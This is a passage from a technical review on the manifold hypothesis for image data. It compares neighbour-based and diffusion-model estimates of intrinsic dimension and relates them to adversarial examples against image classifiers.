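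The square root also affects estimates based on counting neighbours. Pictures within a distance t of a given one are shifted from it by up to about t². For a disc that can move in two directions, their number grows as (t²)², or t⁴, so a nearest-neighbour method would estimate four dimensions instead of two. Blur corrects this only for shifts smaller than the width of the blur, and neighbours in a dataset usually differ by more. This may partly explain why the estimates for simple families of images, such as the rotating hand, came out too high.

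Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, fitted flat patches to the disc surface at different scales. When they halved the neighbourhood, the best-fitting plane turned by about 30 degrees. They also derived a formula for how the plane turns as the images are blurred by different amounts. As the blur approaches zero, each halving of it turns the plane by 26.6 degrees, so the planes never converge. With pixels the turning must eventually stop, but they found that it continues down to the finest scale.

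For stored photographs, the surface is smooth for movements smaller than the blur and strongly curved for larger ones. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 could shift the disc from the first section by less than half a pixel, and a flat patch is still a reasonable approximation over that range.

Blurring the images more would make the surface flatter, but *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* objects that blurring discards fine detail. Blurring would also erase the faint checkerboard from the first section, so it cannot help us decide whether the checkerboard image belongs to the set.

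Blur does not remove the creases that appear when one part of an object hides another. Wakin and colleagues rotated a cube, which has three degrees of freedom. From most viewpoints three faces are visible, and the images have three tangent directions. There are four tangent directions when only two faces are visible, and five when the cube faces the camera. The extra directions appear because tilting the cube forward reveals a different face than tilting it back, so the two tilts change the image along two separate directions instead of one. The set is still three-dimensional at these points, just as a folded sheet of paper is still two-dimensional along its fold. But a method that counts directions with substantial variance would estimate five dimensions where the cube faces the camera.

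### Does each class form its own piece?

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the support of an image distribution is a union of separate pieces, each a connected manifold (up to its boundary points) with its own dimension. This differs from the ordinary manifold hypothesis only if the dimensions differ, since separate pieces of equal dimension together form one manifold. To motivate differing dimensions, the paper gives the example that writing an 8 should involve more choices than writing a 1.

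To test whether the pieces are separate, they use a limitation of generative models that turn a random latent code into an image. They prove that if the generator is continuous and the support of the latent codes is connected, the support of the generated images is connected too. A continuous function turns a connected set into a connected set, so the possible outputs are connected. The support consists of these outputs plus their limit points, and adding limit points cannot split a connected set. For example, a line joins any code that yields a 2 to any code that yields an 8, and the images along that line change without a jump, so the model has to give some probability to the shapes in between.

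If real images form separate pieces, training a separate model on each piece should help. Brown and colleagues used class labels as a guess at the pieces and compared one model for all classes with one model per class, using the same amount of computation. As a control, they split the images at random. The table gives the results for Wasserstein autoencoders (WAEs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), two kinds of generative model, with latent codes of 20 numbers. The scores are Fréchet inception distances (FIDs), which compare the features of generated and real images. Lower scores are better.

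| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAE, one model | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
| WAE, random split | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |
| WAE, split by class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |
| VAE, one model | 110.7 | 100.1 | 93.2 | 213.8 | 198.4 |
| VAE, random split | 155.4 | 125.6 | 115.6 | 232.3 | 220.9 |
| VAE, split by class | 81.5 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 202.4 | 203.3 |

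Splitting by class helped on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with both VAEs and WAEs. On SVHN, the class split did better than the random split for VAEs but worse for WAEs, though the standard errors there were as large as 15.

CIFAR-100 is a clearer exception. Brown and colleagues suggest that its classes, with 500 training images each, are too small. But a random split gives each model equally few images and scored 146.5, almost the same as a single model, so the shortage of images does not by itself explain the class split's FID of 209.9. In a further experiment with a two-stage model, the class split did lower the FID, from 204.0 to 189.5.

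Even consistent improvements would not prove that the classes are disconnected. Under the proposition, a single generator cannot give exactly zero probability to the region between two pieces, but it can make that probability as small as one in a billion by changing the image very steeply over a narrow band of codes. Faults that rare would not noticeably affect the FID. A single model is limited in practice because such steep changes are hard to learn, and they are just as hard to learn if images between the classes exist but are very rare.

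Models for single classes may also do better because they have less variety to learn. The random split does not rule this out, since each of its models has to learn every class from a fraction of the data. A better control would be to take a dataset known to be connected, such as the disc images, and train a separate model for each range of positions. If that also improved the images, improvement from splitting would not be evidence of gaps. Brown and colleagues checked their method on synthetic data made of two separate pieces, which could not reveal this kind of false positive. When they grouped the MNIST images by similarity instead of by label, the FID fell further, to 11.4, so useful groups need not match the classes.

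Some classes may be joined, such as the 1s and 7s in MNIST. Separate pieces would also be hard to reconcile with evidence that paths of fairly probable images connect very different pictures.

Their evidence for different dimensions is stronger. They applied the maximum-likelihood nearest-neighbour estimator to each class separately and found a wide range of values in every dataset except SVHN. Except in SVHN, estimates from random subsets of the same class varied much less than estimates for different classes, so random error does not explain the differences between classes. SVHN may be an exception because house numbers appear against the same variety of walls and lighting whatever the digit.

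The subsets do not rule out systematic error, though, because the estimator's bias depends on dimension, curvature and density, which may all differ between classes. The practical consequences were also small. On CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimated dimensions were harder to classify, but the correlations were only about −0.24 to −0.27. Matching the length of each generator's latent code to its class's estimated dimension worked no better than using the same length for every class.

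### Different dimensions within one class

In a union of separate manifolds, each connected piece still has a single dimension. Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that the dimension varies even within a connected piece. They generated 50,000 images, each of a rectangle and a disc in a 16-by-16-pixel frame. One number set the rectangle's position and size, and another set the disc's. Most of the images formed a two-dimensional sheet. But when one shape hid the other or moved out of the frame, only one number affected the picture. The estimated local dimension was below 1.5 for 27% of the images, which lay along curves attached to the sheet.

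One proposal is that natural images lie near a CW complex, a shape built from cells of different dimensions. A cell can be a point, a piece of a curve, a piece of a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and its boundary consists of lower-dimensional cells. A balloon on a string is an example, since the balloon is a surface and the string is a curve. Portraits could have this structure because a beard adds several ways for the picture to vary, and these disappear as the beard shrinks to nothing. Changes in lighting, and objects too far away to show any detail, could also make the dimension vary. Where a low-dimensional cell meets a high-dimensional one, there is no single tangent plane, so there is no well-defined way to split an attack into a part along the surface and a part that leaves it.

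The hypothesis that natural images form a CW complex is hard to refute because it allows so many shapes, including any bounded smooth manifold. Wang and Wang prove that a generator with ReLU activations, a common type of piecewise-linear network, always produces a CW complex. Such generators can therefore represent this structure, but that is not evidence that photographs have it.

For evidence from real images, Wang and Wang use an indicator based on the local dimension estimates. For each image, let m be the mean log ratio in the maximum-likelihood estimator, so that 1/m is the estimated local dimension. The indicator is

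I = (k − 1) × (variance of m) / (mean of m)²

On a manifold where density is constant across each neighbourhood, m is the average of k − 1 independent quantities, each with mean 1/d and standard deviation 1/d, so its variance is 1/((k − 1)d²) and the indicator equals 1 in any dimension. For the rectangle and disc images, the indicator was 3.55 with k = 20, 8.55 with k = 50 and 17.25 with k = 100.

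These values mostly match what a real mixture of dimensions would produce. If 1/d varies between images with a standard deviation of c times its mean, the expected indicator is about 1 + kc². A mixture of 27% one-dimensional and 73% two-dimensional points has c² = 0.122, which gives expected indicators of 3.4, 7.1 and 13.2 for the three values of k. The measured values are higher than these, and the gap widens as k grows, so using larger neighbourhoods probably raises the indicator further.

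Wang and Wang tested natural images from six datasets, ranging from MNIST to ImageNet, and found that the indicator was above 1 in every class they tested. They conclude that the dimension varies within classes.

### Could uneven density produce the same result?

Multiplying by k makes the indicator very sensitive. With k = 100, an estimation error in 1/d that varies by 20% from image to image is enough to raise the indicator to 5, even if the true dimension is the same everywhere. Uneven density or curvature could cause such errors.

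The neighbourhoods were also large. Wang and Wang used 5,000 images per class for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, but only 1,000 for ImageNet and 500 for CIFAR-100. With k = 100, a neighbourhood in CIFAR-100 contains a fifth of the class. In an evenly filled 26-dimensional ball, such a neighbourhood would reach about 94% of the way from the centre to the edge, so the assumption of constant density is even less plausible here than for the whole-dataset estimates.

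As a control, Wang and Wang drew the same number of points from ellipsoids in spaces of similar dimension. The indicator stayed close to 1, so a small sample in a high-dimensional space is not enough to raise it. But they did not test a manifold with uneven density. The density on the ellipsoids was smooth, while a class of photographs may contain tight groups of similar pictures and unusual ones far from all the others.

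Their experiments on what causes dimension to vary are more informative. They started with images in which two handwritten digits, one above the other, slide horizontally, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the images | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| A block can hide one digit completely | 2.33 | 4.57 | 21.2 |
| A block can hide one digit partly | 1.12 | 1.54 | 5.26 |
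| One digit can leave the frame | 1.94 | 2.97 | 5.59 |
| A line appears in half of the images | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| Lighting varies | 1.16 | 1.46 | 3.04 |
| The scale varies | 1.57 | 2.11 | 3.44 |

Only two numbers vary across the unchanged images, yet the indicator rises to 1.26 as k grows. The partial block never hides a whole digit, so moving the digit always changes the picture, but the indicator still reaches 5.26. Varying the light also makes some movements faint without making them disappear. A high value can therefore mean that some variations are hard to see in certain images, even though the exact number of dimensions stays the same.

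Wang and Wang list this as one of their causes, concentration near a lower-dimensional part. It weakens the case for a strict CW complex more than the case against a uniform manifold. The indicator also stayed above 1 for natural images with k = 20, so neighbourhood size probably doesn't explain the whole result. Objects in real scenes constantly hide each other, so photographs of a class probably differ in their number of visible variations. But the indicator doesn't separate the spread due to changes in dimension from the spread due to uneven density.

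### Looking for singular points directly

A singular point is one near which a set does not look like flat space, such as the point where the string meets the balloon. *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (von Rohrscheidt and Rieck, 2022) looks for such points by examining the neighbours of each data point that lie between an inner and an outer radius. On a two-dimensional surface, these neighbours form a ring. Around a point where a doughnut's surface has been pinched, they form two separate rings. The method compares the holes in this shell of neighbours with those in a shell of random points from flat space of the same dimension, and averages the difference over many pairs of radii. A high average difference suggests a singular point.

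The method worked on shapes with known singular points, including pairs of spheres that touch at one point. On images, it produced no clear singular points but a range of scores, from 1.1 to 5.3 for MNIST and from 1.3 to 5.6 for Fashion-MNIST. Simple shapes, such as the digit 1 and trousers, had the lowest scores. Images that a simple classifier got wrong had somewhat higher scores on average, 0.39 against 0.33 for MNIST after rescaling. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck suggest that the score might help detect adversarial examples, but they did not test this.

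The image scores are difficult to interpret because the calculation assumed that every image had a local dimension of 10. The paper acknowledges that the method's reliability depends on that number being right. If the dimension varies between digits, a high score might only mean that 10 was the wrong dimension for that image.

The sample was probably also too small. For the touching spheres, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck used 20,000 points in two dimensions and multiplied that number by ten for each additional dimension to keep the density constant. At that rate, a ten-dimensional set would need about two trillion images, but they drew their images from samples of 10,000.

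## Why do diffusion models give different estimates of dimension?

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and the noise they fail to remove gives an estimate of dimension. For handwritten digits this estimate is often above 100, whereas methods that use distances between neighbouring images give about 13. The estimates differ partly because the diffusion estimate depends on the noise level researchers choose, and partly because the neighbour-based methods need more images than they are given. Diffusion estimates also depend on the network and on whether researchers report an average or a maximum.

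### Noise that a denoiser cannot remove

Suppose the data evenly fill a flat d-dimensional plane in a D-dimensional space. We add independent Gaussian noise of variance t to each coordinate of a data point x, which gives a noisy point y. The ideal denoiser, meaning the one with the smallest mean squared error, returns the average of all the data points that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y. These points all lie on the plane, so the denoiser removes the noise in the D − d directions perpendicular to it. Noise along the plane moves x to another equally likely data point, so the denoiser can't remove it. The expected squared error is therefore t in each of the d directions along the plane and zero in the rest, or t × d in total.

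With a three-dimensional plane in a 784-dimensional space and t = 0.01, the noise has an average squared length of 7.84, and the denoiser reduces this to 0.03. Dividing 0.03 by t gives the plane's dimension, 3.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, use this result to define dimension for any distribution, flat or not. The effective dimensionality at an image x and noise variance t is

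d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) × E‖x − x̂(y)‖²

where x̂(y) is the ideal denoiser's output and E is the average over the noise.

Real data vary by a limited amount in each direction. If the data are Gaussian with variance s² in some direction and the noise has variance t, that direction adds s²/(s² + t) to the average effective dimensionality. This contribution is close to 1 when the data vary much more than the noise and close to 0 when they vary much less. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 1,000 in four directions, 1 in three and 0.0001 in three. The formula gives it a different effective dimensionality at each noise scale, and each is correct at that scale: about 10 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, about 7 at 0.1 and about 4 at 6.

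The dimension also determines how fast noise lowers the density. Noise spreads the probability into the D − d directions off the plane, so the density at a point on the plane is proportional to σ^(−(D − d)), where σ = √t is the standard deviation of the noise. A plot of log density against log σ therefore has slope d − D. *LIDL* (Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this in two dimensions. Doubling a small σ leaves the density in the middle of a filled square unchanged, halves it in the middle of a line segment, and quarters it at an isolated point. Guth and colleagues show that the slope of the log-log plot, averaged over noisy versions of x, gives exactly the same effective dimensionality as the denoising error.

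Researchers usually describe a diffusion model by its score, the gradient of log probability, which points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. The score equals the denoised image minus the noisy one, divided by t, so a network that gives the score also gives the denoised image, and vice versa.

### Counting the directions off the manifold

Close to a manifold, the ideal denoiser returns roughly the nearest point on it, so the score is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds* (Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues, 2024) proves that the score's direction converges to the direction of the nearest point as the noise shrinks to zero. Uneven density adds a component along the manifold, but at low noise this is negligible compared with the perpendicular component.

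To estimate the dimension d at one image, they make 4 × D copies of it with a low level of noise and compute the score at each copy. If the manifold looks flat at that scale, the scores together span the D − d directions perpendicular to it. They put the scores in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how far the scores extend in each of D mutually perpendicular directions. About D − d of these values should be large and the other d close to zero. They sort the values from largest to smallest and estimate d as the number of values after the largest drop.

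The right drop can be hard to find. When Kamkari and colleagues applied this rule to a flat 200-dimensional set in 800 dimensions, the estimate was 800. In such cases the first few singular values were much larger than the rest, so the largest drop came too early. A different cut-off rule gave 207. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) uses the ratio of consecutive singular values instead of their difference, which proved more robust.

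On MNIST, Stanczuk and colleagues' estimates ranged from 66 dimensions for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. As a check, they trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at a length of 13, the neighbour-based estimate, and levelled off near their own estimate. This shows that 13 numbers are too few for these autoencoders, but the manifold could still have 13 dimensions or fewer. A circle, for example, has one dimension, yet no continuous code with a single number can reproduce all of it. The shortest code for a strongly curved surface may also be hard for a network to learn.

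### Measuring the slope of the log density

Tempczyk and colleagues estimate the slope directly. They add noise of several strengths to the data and train a separate normalizing flow, a generative model that can compute densities, on each noisy version. For each image, they fit a straight line to log density against log σ and add its slope to D to estimate the dimension d. They prove that, for a smooth manifold and small σ, the log density is (d − D) log σ plus a bounded term. The result also holds for unions of manifolds with different dimensions. For example, where a line crosses a sheet, the estimate is the lower dimension, 1.

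FLIPD, the method of Kamkari and colleagues, needs only one diffusion model and one noise level. It uses the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise spreads it, to calculate the slope from the score. For a diffusion model that adds noise without rescaling the image, the estimate is

FLIPD = D + σ² (tr ∇s + ‖s‖²)

Here s is the score at the clean image for noise level σ, and tr ∇s is the sum of the rates at which each component of the score changes along its own coordinate. On a flat, evenly filled plane, s is zero at every data point. The score changes at rate −1/σ² in each of the D − d directions perpendicular to the plane, so the formula gives D − (D − d) = d. Kamkari and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to d for flat sets and conjecture that it also does for curved ones. FLIPD takes 0.13 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 10.8 seconds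 for the singular-value method.

Both slope methods calculate the dimension as a small difference between two large numbers. If a CIFAR-10 image has 30 dimensions, the slope is 30 − 3,072 = −3,042, and a 1% error in the slope is enough to double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

### The training loss as an estimate

Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimate dimension from the denoising error. Many diffusion models train by predicting the added noise, rescaled to a variance of 1, so their loss is the squared error divided by t. Yeats and colleagues prove that the average loss can't be lower than d if the noise is small enough for the manifold to look flat and evenly filled. The noisy image contains no information about the noise along the manifold, so the expected error in each of those d directions is at least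 1, while the error in directions perpendicular to the manifold can fall to zero.

A real network also makes errors in directions perpendicular to the manifold, which raises the estimate. An avoidable error of 0.01 in each of 3,000 directions adds 30 dimensions. When the noise is larger, the loss can be lower than d, because directions in which the data vary less than the noise no longer count.

Yeats and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator that works with compressed images, representing a 256 by 256 pixel image with 16,384 numbers instead of 196,608. They generated pictures from the prompt "a photo of a cat" and estimated the dimension of the compressed versions at several noise levels. The estimates were close to the maximum of 16,384 at low noise and fell to zero at high noise. They note that even the highest estimates are below 8.4% of the number of pixel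 values. But the compression imposes this limit whatever the pictures contain, and the model itself generated the pictures, so we can learn little about photographs from this result.

FLIPD gave higher estimates than the loss on the same pictures, and some of this difference would remain even with a perfect network. If the data are Gaussian and noise makes up a share u of the total variance in some direction, the loss counts that direction as 1 − u on average. FLIPD, which uses the score at the clean image, counts it as 1 − u². When the data and the noise have equal variance in that direction (u = 0.5), the loss counts it as 0.5 and FLIPD counts it as 0.75.

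### The estimates side by side

| Method and study | What the figure is | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Larger images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, Pope and colleagues | average, k from 3 to 20 | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 (ImageNet) |
| Maximum likelihood, Stanczuk and colleagues | whole data set, k of 5 and 20 | 13–14 | – | – |
| Singular values of scores, Stanczuk and colleagues | highest estimate for each digit | 66–152 | – | – |
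| FLIPD, Kamkari and colleagues | average over images | about 130 | no reliable figure | – |
| Denoising loss, Yeats and colleagues | range over noise levels | – | – | 0 to most of 16,384 (compressed, generated) |
| Effective dimensionality, Guth and colleagues | range over noise levels | – | – | 0 to 4,096 (small greyscale ImageNet) |

Tempczyk and colleagues are not in the table because they mainly used LIDL to rank images by complexity.

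### Tests with a known dimension

Several groups tested these methods on artificial data. Stanczuk and colleagues made images of blurred blobs with 10, 20 and 100 degrees of freedom. Their method gave estimates of 12, 21 and 98, while the maximum-likelihood estimator with five neighbours gave 8.9, 16.3 and 39.7. Their method also gave the correct dimension, 1, for a curve that winds through 100 dimensions.

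Kamkari and colleagues drew a million points from each of a range of shapes. For a mixture of flat sets with 10, 30 and 90 dimensions, FLIPD was wrong by 1.3 dimensions on average and the maximum-likelihood estimator by 41. FLIPD also ranked points from sets of different dimension correctly in all 11 mixtures. Its accuracy in high dimensions is less certain. For a curved 500-dimensional set, they report an average estimate of 583 and a mean absolute error of 22. These figures can't both describe the same estimates, because an average of 583 implies a mean absolute error of at least 83.

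Tempczyk and colleagues tested LIDL on datasets of up to 4,000 dimensions. It was accurate to within about 1% for Gaussian data that filled the whole space, but such data is easy for a normalizing flow to model because the flow builds its density from a simple distribution. When a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian lay in a 2,000-dimensional space, LIDL's estimates were 11% or 30% too high, depending on the type of flow.

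Neighbour-based methods are sometimes more accurate than diffusion models. Yeats and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 points from each of five shapes, one of them a 32-dimensional torus. On the torus, the neighbour-based maximum-likelihood estimator had an average error of about 3. The denoising loss had an error of 4 to 17 with a transformer, depending on the noise level, and about 29 with a simpler, fully connected network.

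An error of 29 out of 32 may mean that the simpler network had memorized its training points. When the noise is low, the ideal denoiser for a finite list of points returns the nearest one. It makes almost no error, so the estimated dimension is zero. Diffusion models can give useful estimates only if they fill in the space between the training images plausibly rather than learning the training set exactly. They don't need closely packed data, as neighbour-based methods do, because they rely on assumptions built into the network about what lies between the data points.

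### Where the gaps come from

A shortage of images probably doesn't explain the whole gap on MNIST, though the tests allow only a rough comparison. Across three of these studies, sets with a true dimension of 100 had maximum-likelihood estimates between 28 and 51. The estimate for MNIST is about 13, and it should have been much higher if MNIST really had 130 dimensions and resembled these test sets.

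Scale probably explains much of the remaining difference between estimates. A small change in stroke thickness counts as a full dimension if it exceeds the noise, but it hardly affects the distance between two people's handwriting. The number of images determines the scale at which a neighbour-based method measures dimension. But when Tempczyk and colleagues tested LIDL on points from a thin rectangle, its estimates at a given noise level stayed the same however many points they used.

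Researchers still have to choose the noise level. On Fashion-MNIST, with pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, a noise standard deviation above 0.1 gave a group of dark clothes an estimated dimension of about zero. At very low noise levels, the estimate can reflect the rounding of pixel values, which makes stored images isolated points with dimension zero. Researchers usually train normalizing flows on images with a little random noise added to hide the rounding, and this noise, like sensor noise, has the full dimension D.

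Kamkari and colleagues calculate FLIPD at 50 noise levels and look for the point where the estimate levels off. For MNIST, it leveled off at 130, when the noise was about a third as large as the standard deviation of the pixel values. Noise that large is clearly visible, so the estimate doesn't describe the finest detail in the images.

This procedure worked only with fully connected networks. When Kamkari and colleagues switched to U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image generation, the generated images looked better, but the curves either did not level off or did so at negative dimensions. The researchers suggest that U-Nets give too much weight to fine detail. With an exact score, FLIPD cannot be negative, so the networks' scores must have been inaccurate. One possible reason is that FLIPD gives a clean image to a network trained on noisy ones. Yeats and colleagues also found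 negative FLIPD estimates at high noise with Stable Diffusion 2, which uses a U-Net, but not with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer.

The MNIST estimates of 130 and 152 also agree less well than they seem to, because FLIPD's 130 is an average over images, while 152 is the highest estimate that Stanczuk and colleagues found for any image they tested. They report the maximum because it was the most accurate choice on their artificial data. The mean of their ten maxima, one for each digit, is 119, so their average over all images must be even lower. Part of the difference between 152 and the neighbour-based estimate of 13 also comes from comparing the most complex images with the whole data set.

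### Complexity and file size

Even where the absolute numbers are unreliable, the estimates rank images consistently. Kamkari and colleagues compared the estimates with each image's size as a PNG file, a format that compresses images without losing information. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that both measures put the images in the same order.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
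|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Singular values of scores | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| ESS (angles between neighbours) | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Local PCA | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

With a U-Net, FLIPD ranked images usefully even though its dimension estimates were not useful in themselves. Images with higher estimates contain more detail and texture. Tempczyk and colleagues found a similar order with LIDL, and classifiers were less accurate on images with higher estimated dimensions.

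File size is only an indirect check because PNG compression predicts pixels from their neighbours, which makes it sensitive to fine texture. A grainy photograph of a blank wall makes a large file although it shows very little. As the noise level rises, fine texture affects the dimension estimate less, and the estimate's correlation with file size falls. For high-resolution photographs, Kamkari and colleagues preferred the ranking of images at a moderate noise level, which they judged to reflect image content better than file size does.

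## Is there a sharp manifold at all, or only a density that thins out?

Natural images probably do not lie on a sharply defined surface. Noise and small distortions let every photograph vary slightly in all directions of pixel space, so whether an image is "on" or "off" the manifold depends on the chosen scale or probability threshold. At the scale of typical adversarial attacks, some photographs can vary in only a few directions and others in almost all. Explanations of adversarial examples could refer to low probability instead of being "off the manifold", but low probability is a poor guide to whether an image looks natural.

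### How noise removes the edge

Besides the sensor noise described earlier, lenses blur a scene by different amounts, compression leaves faint patterns, and rounding to 256 levels moves each pixel value by up to half a level. Rounding alone typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 0.06, an eighth of the usual budget of 0.5.

The soft-edged discs from the first section show the effect on a surface. Suppose a camera adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a disc image. Every possible image now has some probability, and the density falls with the distance r from the surface roughly as exp(−r²/2σ²). The image with the faint checkerboard is about 1.2 from the surface. If σ is 0.01, a typical noisy photograph of a disc is only 0.28 from the surface, and the checkerboard image is about 10^3,100 times less probable. If σ is 0.044, a typical photograph is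 also about 1.2 from the surface, and the checkerboard image is about as probable as a typical photograph. The discs are the same in both cases, so only the noise determines whether the checkerboard image is unusual.

For real photographs, nobody knows the surface or the full range of distortions. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) call it incredibly hard to decide whether a natural image is on the manifold, giving lenses and compression as examples of the difficulty. A pattern that one camera never produces may be common in pictures from another.

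### Thickening a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats generated artificial images of curves, each 60 by 60 pixels, and trained a network to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A hundred points determine each drawing, so the set of possible drawings has at most 200 dimensions in a space of 3,600. After training on 66 million drawings, the network classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. An attack that could change only the numbers that generate the curve reduced accuracy to 94.8%. An attack on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15 reduced it to 12.86%, and almost all the resulting images were outside the set of possible drawings.

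They then trained a network on drawings with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. They compare this to inflating the manifold like a balloon, because images close to a clean drawing now belong to the training distribution. The noise has a typical L2 length of 4.8, so a change of 0.15 stays well inside the inflated manifold. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%.

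This result fits the off-manifold explanation, but training with noise also makes a network's output change more gradually, which could protect it whatever the shape of the data. The result also may not apply to photographs, since Kindermans and Staats note that noise training had been much less effective in earlier work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Their experiment also gives a reason to doubt that low probability alone explains the errors. Two changes of equal length to a clean drawing are equally probable under the noise, yet the attack caused far more errors than random noise of the same length. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality partly explains this difference. It implies that if the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of a drawing, at least half of the noisy versions are within 0.19 of an error, which is small compared with the noise's length of 4.8. An attack can search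 for that nearby error, which a random change of the same size would rarely reach.

### Independent regions

Even without noise, photographs may have many dimensions because distant parts of a scene vary almost independently. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* models this with a Markov random field, in which each pixel depends directly only on nearby pixels. Distant regions are then independent given the pixels between them. Their dimensions add up, so an image twice as wide and twice as high would have about four times as many.

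The model also weakens a common argument for the manifold hypothesis, that networks could not learn the distribution of images from so few examples unless that distribution were low-dimensional. Its main theorem assumes that the density is positive everywhere, so there is no thin surface. With n training images, a neural network's error can still shrink about as fast as n^(−1/(4+r)), where r is the size of the largest group of pixels that all depend directly on each other. Without the Markov assumption, no method can do better than n^(−1/(2+D)), where D is the number of pixels. For greyscale CIFAR-10 images, D is 1,024 and the proposed value of r is 9, a block of 3 by 3 pixels. Halving the error then takes about 8,000 (2^13) times as many images, instead of 2^1,026 times.

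The evidence for such small blocks is limited. It consists mostly of plots of pixel pairs from 100 images, in which two pixels four columns apart looked unrelated once the value of a pixel next to one of them was held fixed. Plots of pairs can't reveal more complicated dependence, such as the dependence between the two ends of a car. The model is also meant to complement the manifold hypothesis, which still describes the strong dependence between neighbouring pixels.

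Older evidence suggests that dimension varies within a single photograph. *The Local Low-Dimensionality of Natural Images* (Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues, 2014) applied pairs of filters that respond to edges in different directions. In areas with a clear orientation, such as edges, the two responses were often strongly correlated, so they lay close to a line instead of filling a plane. The correlations were typically weaker in noise images with the same amount of variation at each spatial frequency.

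### A density learned from photographs

Guth and colleagues trained a network to estimate the log probability density of a photograph directly. Their main analysis uses greyscale ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, so D = 4,096.

An ordinary diffusion model learns only the score, the gradient of log probability. Adding up the gradient along a path between two images should give the difference in their log probabilities, but this fails if the path crosses a region with no data. Guth and colleagues show this with a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Nearly all samples lie close to one of two spheres, with radii of about 32 and 126. A network trained only on the gradient misestimated the difference in log probability between the spheres.

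To solve this, they also train the network on the rate at which log probability changes as the noise increases. Enough noise merges the two groups, so the network can compare them through their noisy versions. At the highest noise level, the distribution is almost exactly a Gaussian with a known density, which fixes the overall scale.

To test whether the results depend on the particular training images, they trained two networks on separate halves of a colour version of the dataset. With small training sets the networks disagreed widely, but with 100,000 images each they gave nearly the same log probabilities. The remaining disagreement was about 0.1 decibels per dimension, which is still a factor of about 10^41 in density for an image with 4,096 dimensions. That factor is small only compared with the range across the 50,000 greyscale test images, whose densities spanned a ratio of about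 10^14,000.

The photographs with the highest probability density show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, and those with the lowest are full of texture. The chance of drawing a given kind of image is its density multiplied by the volume that such images fill. Textured images still appear in a sample of 50,000 because they must fill a vastly larger volume, which almost cancels out their low density.

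Guth and colleagues use the average log probability to estimate that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible greyscale images of this size are natural. As with the cube in the first section, such a small share doesn't imply a low dimension.

### Dimension at the scale of an attack

Guth and colleagues used the network's denoising errors to measure effective dimensionality, as described in the previous section. At the same noise level, the most probable photographs had low-dimensional neighbourhoods and the least probable had nearly full-dimensional ones. For noise variances between 10^−9 and 10^−2, with pixel values from 0 to 1, almost the whole range of dimensions occurred in the dataset.

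Their denoising results for colour images, where D = 12,288, also imply average values for the effective dimensionality, because the share of the noise variance that remains after denoising equals the effective dimensionality divided by D.

| Standard deviation of the noise (levels out of 255) | Share of noise variance remaining | Implied average dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | 11,100 |
| 1.4 | 60% | 7,300 |
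| 8 | 27% | 3,300 |
| 45 | 8% | 970 |
| 255 | 1.3% | 160 |

The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, and its square is about 0.001. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 therefore has about the same length as typical noise in the third row. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 corresponds to noise of 4 levels, and the CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5 to about 2.3 levels. All three are within the range where photographs differ most in dimension. The comparison with CIFAR-10 is only approximate, because its images are smaller and their neighbouring pixels are less alike.

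At this scale, a picture of a bird in an empty sky probably has many directions that lead to improbable images, whereas a close-up of gravel has few. The off-manifold explanation therefore fits the bird picture much better than the gravel picture. Guth and colleagues did not test whether classifiers are easier to attack on one kind of picture than the other.

Like other estimates from denoising errors, these dimensions are upper bounds, and at the finest scales they can be very loose. The weakest noise used in training had a standard deviation of about 0.008 intensity levels, so rounding each pixel of a stored image to the nearest whole level would have removed all of it. The network removed only about 2%. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that rounding limits the resolution to noise of about one intensity level, and that results for noise weaker than any used in training depend only on the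 network's design. They also have no proof that their training method gives accurate log probabilities. Agreement between two networks of the same design cannot rule out an error that both share.

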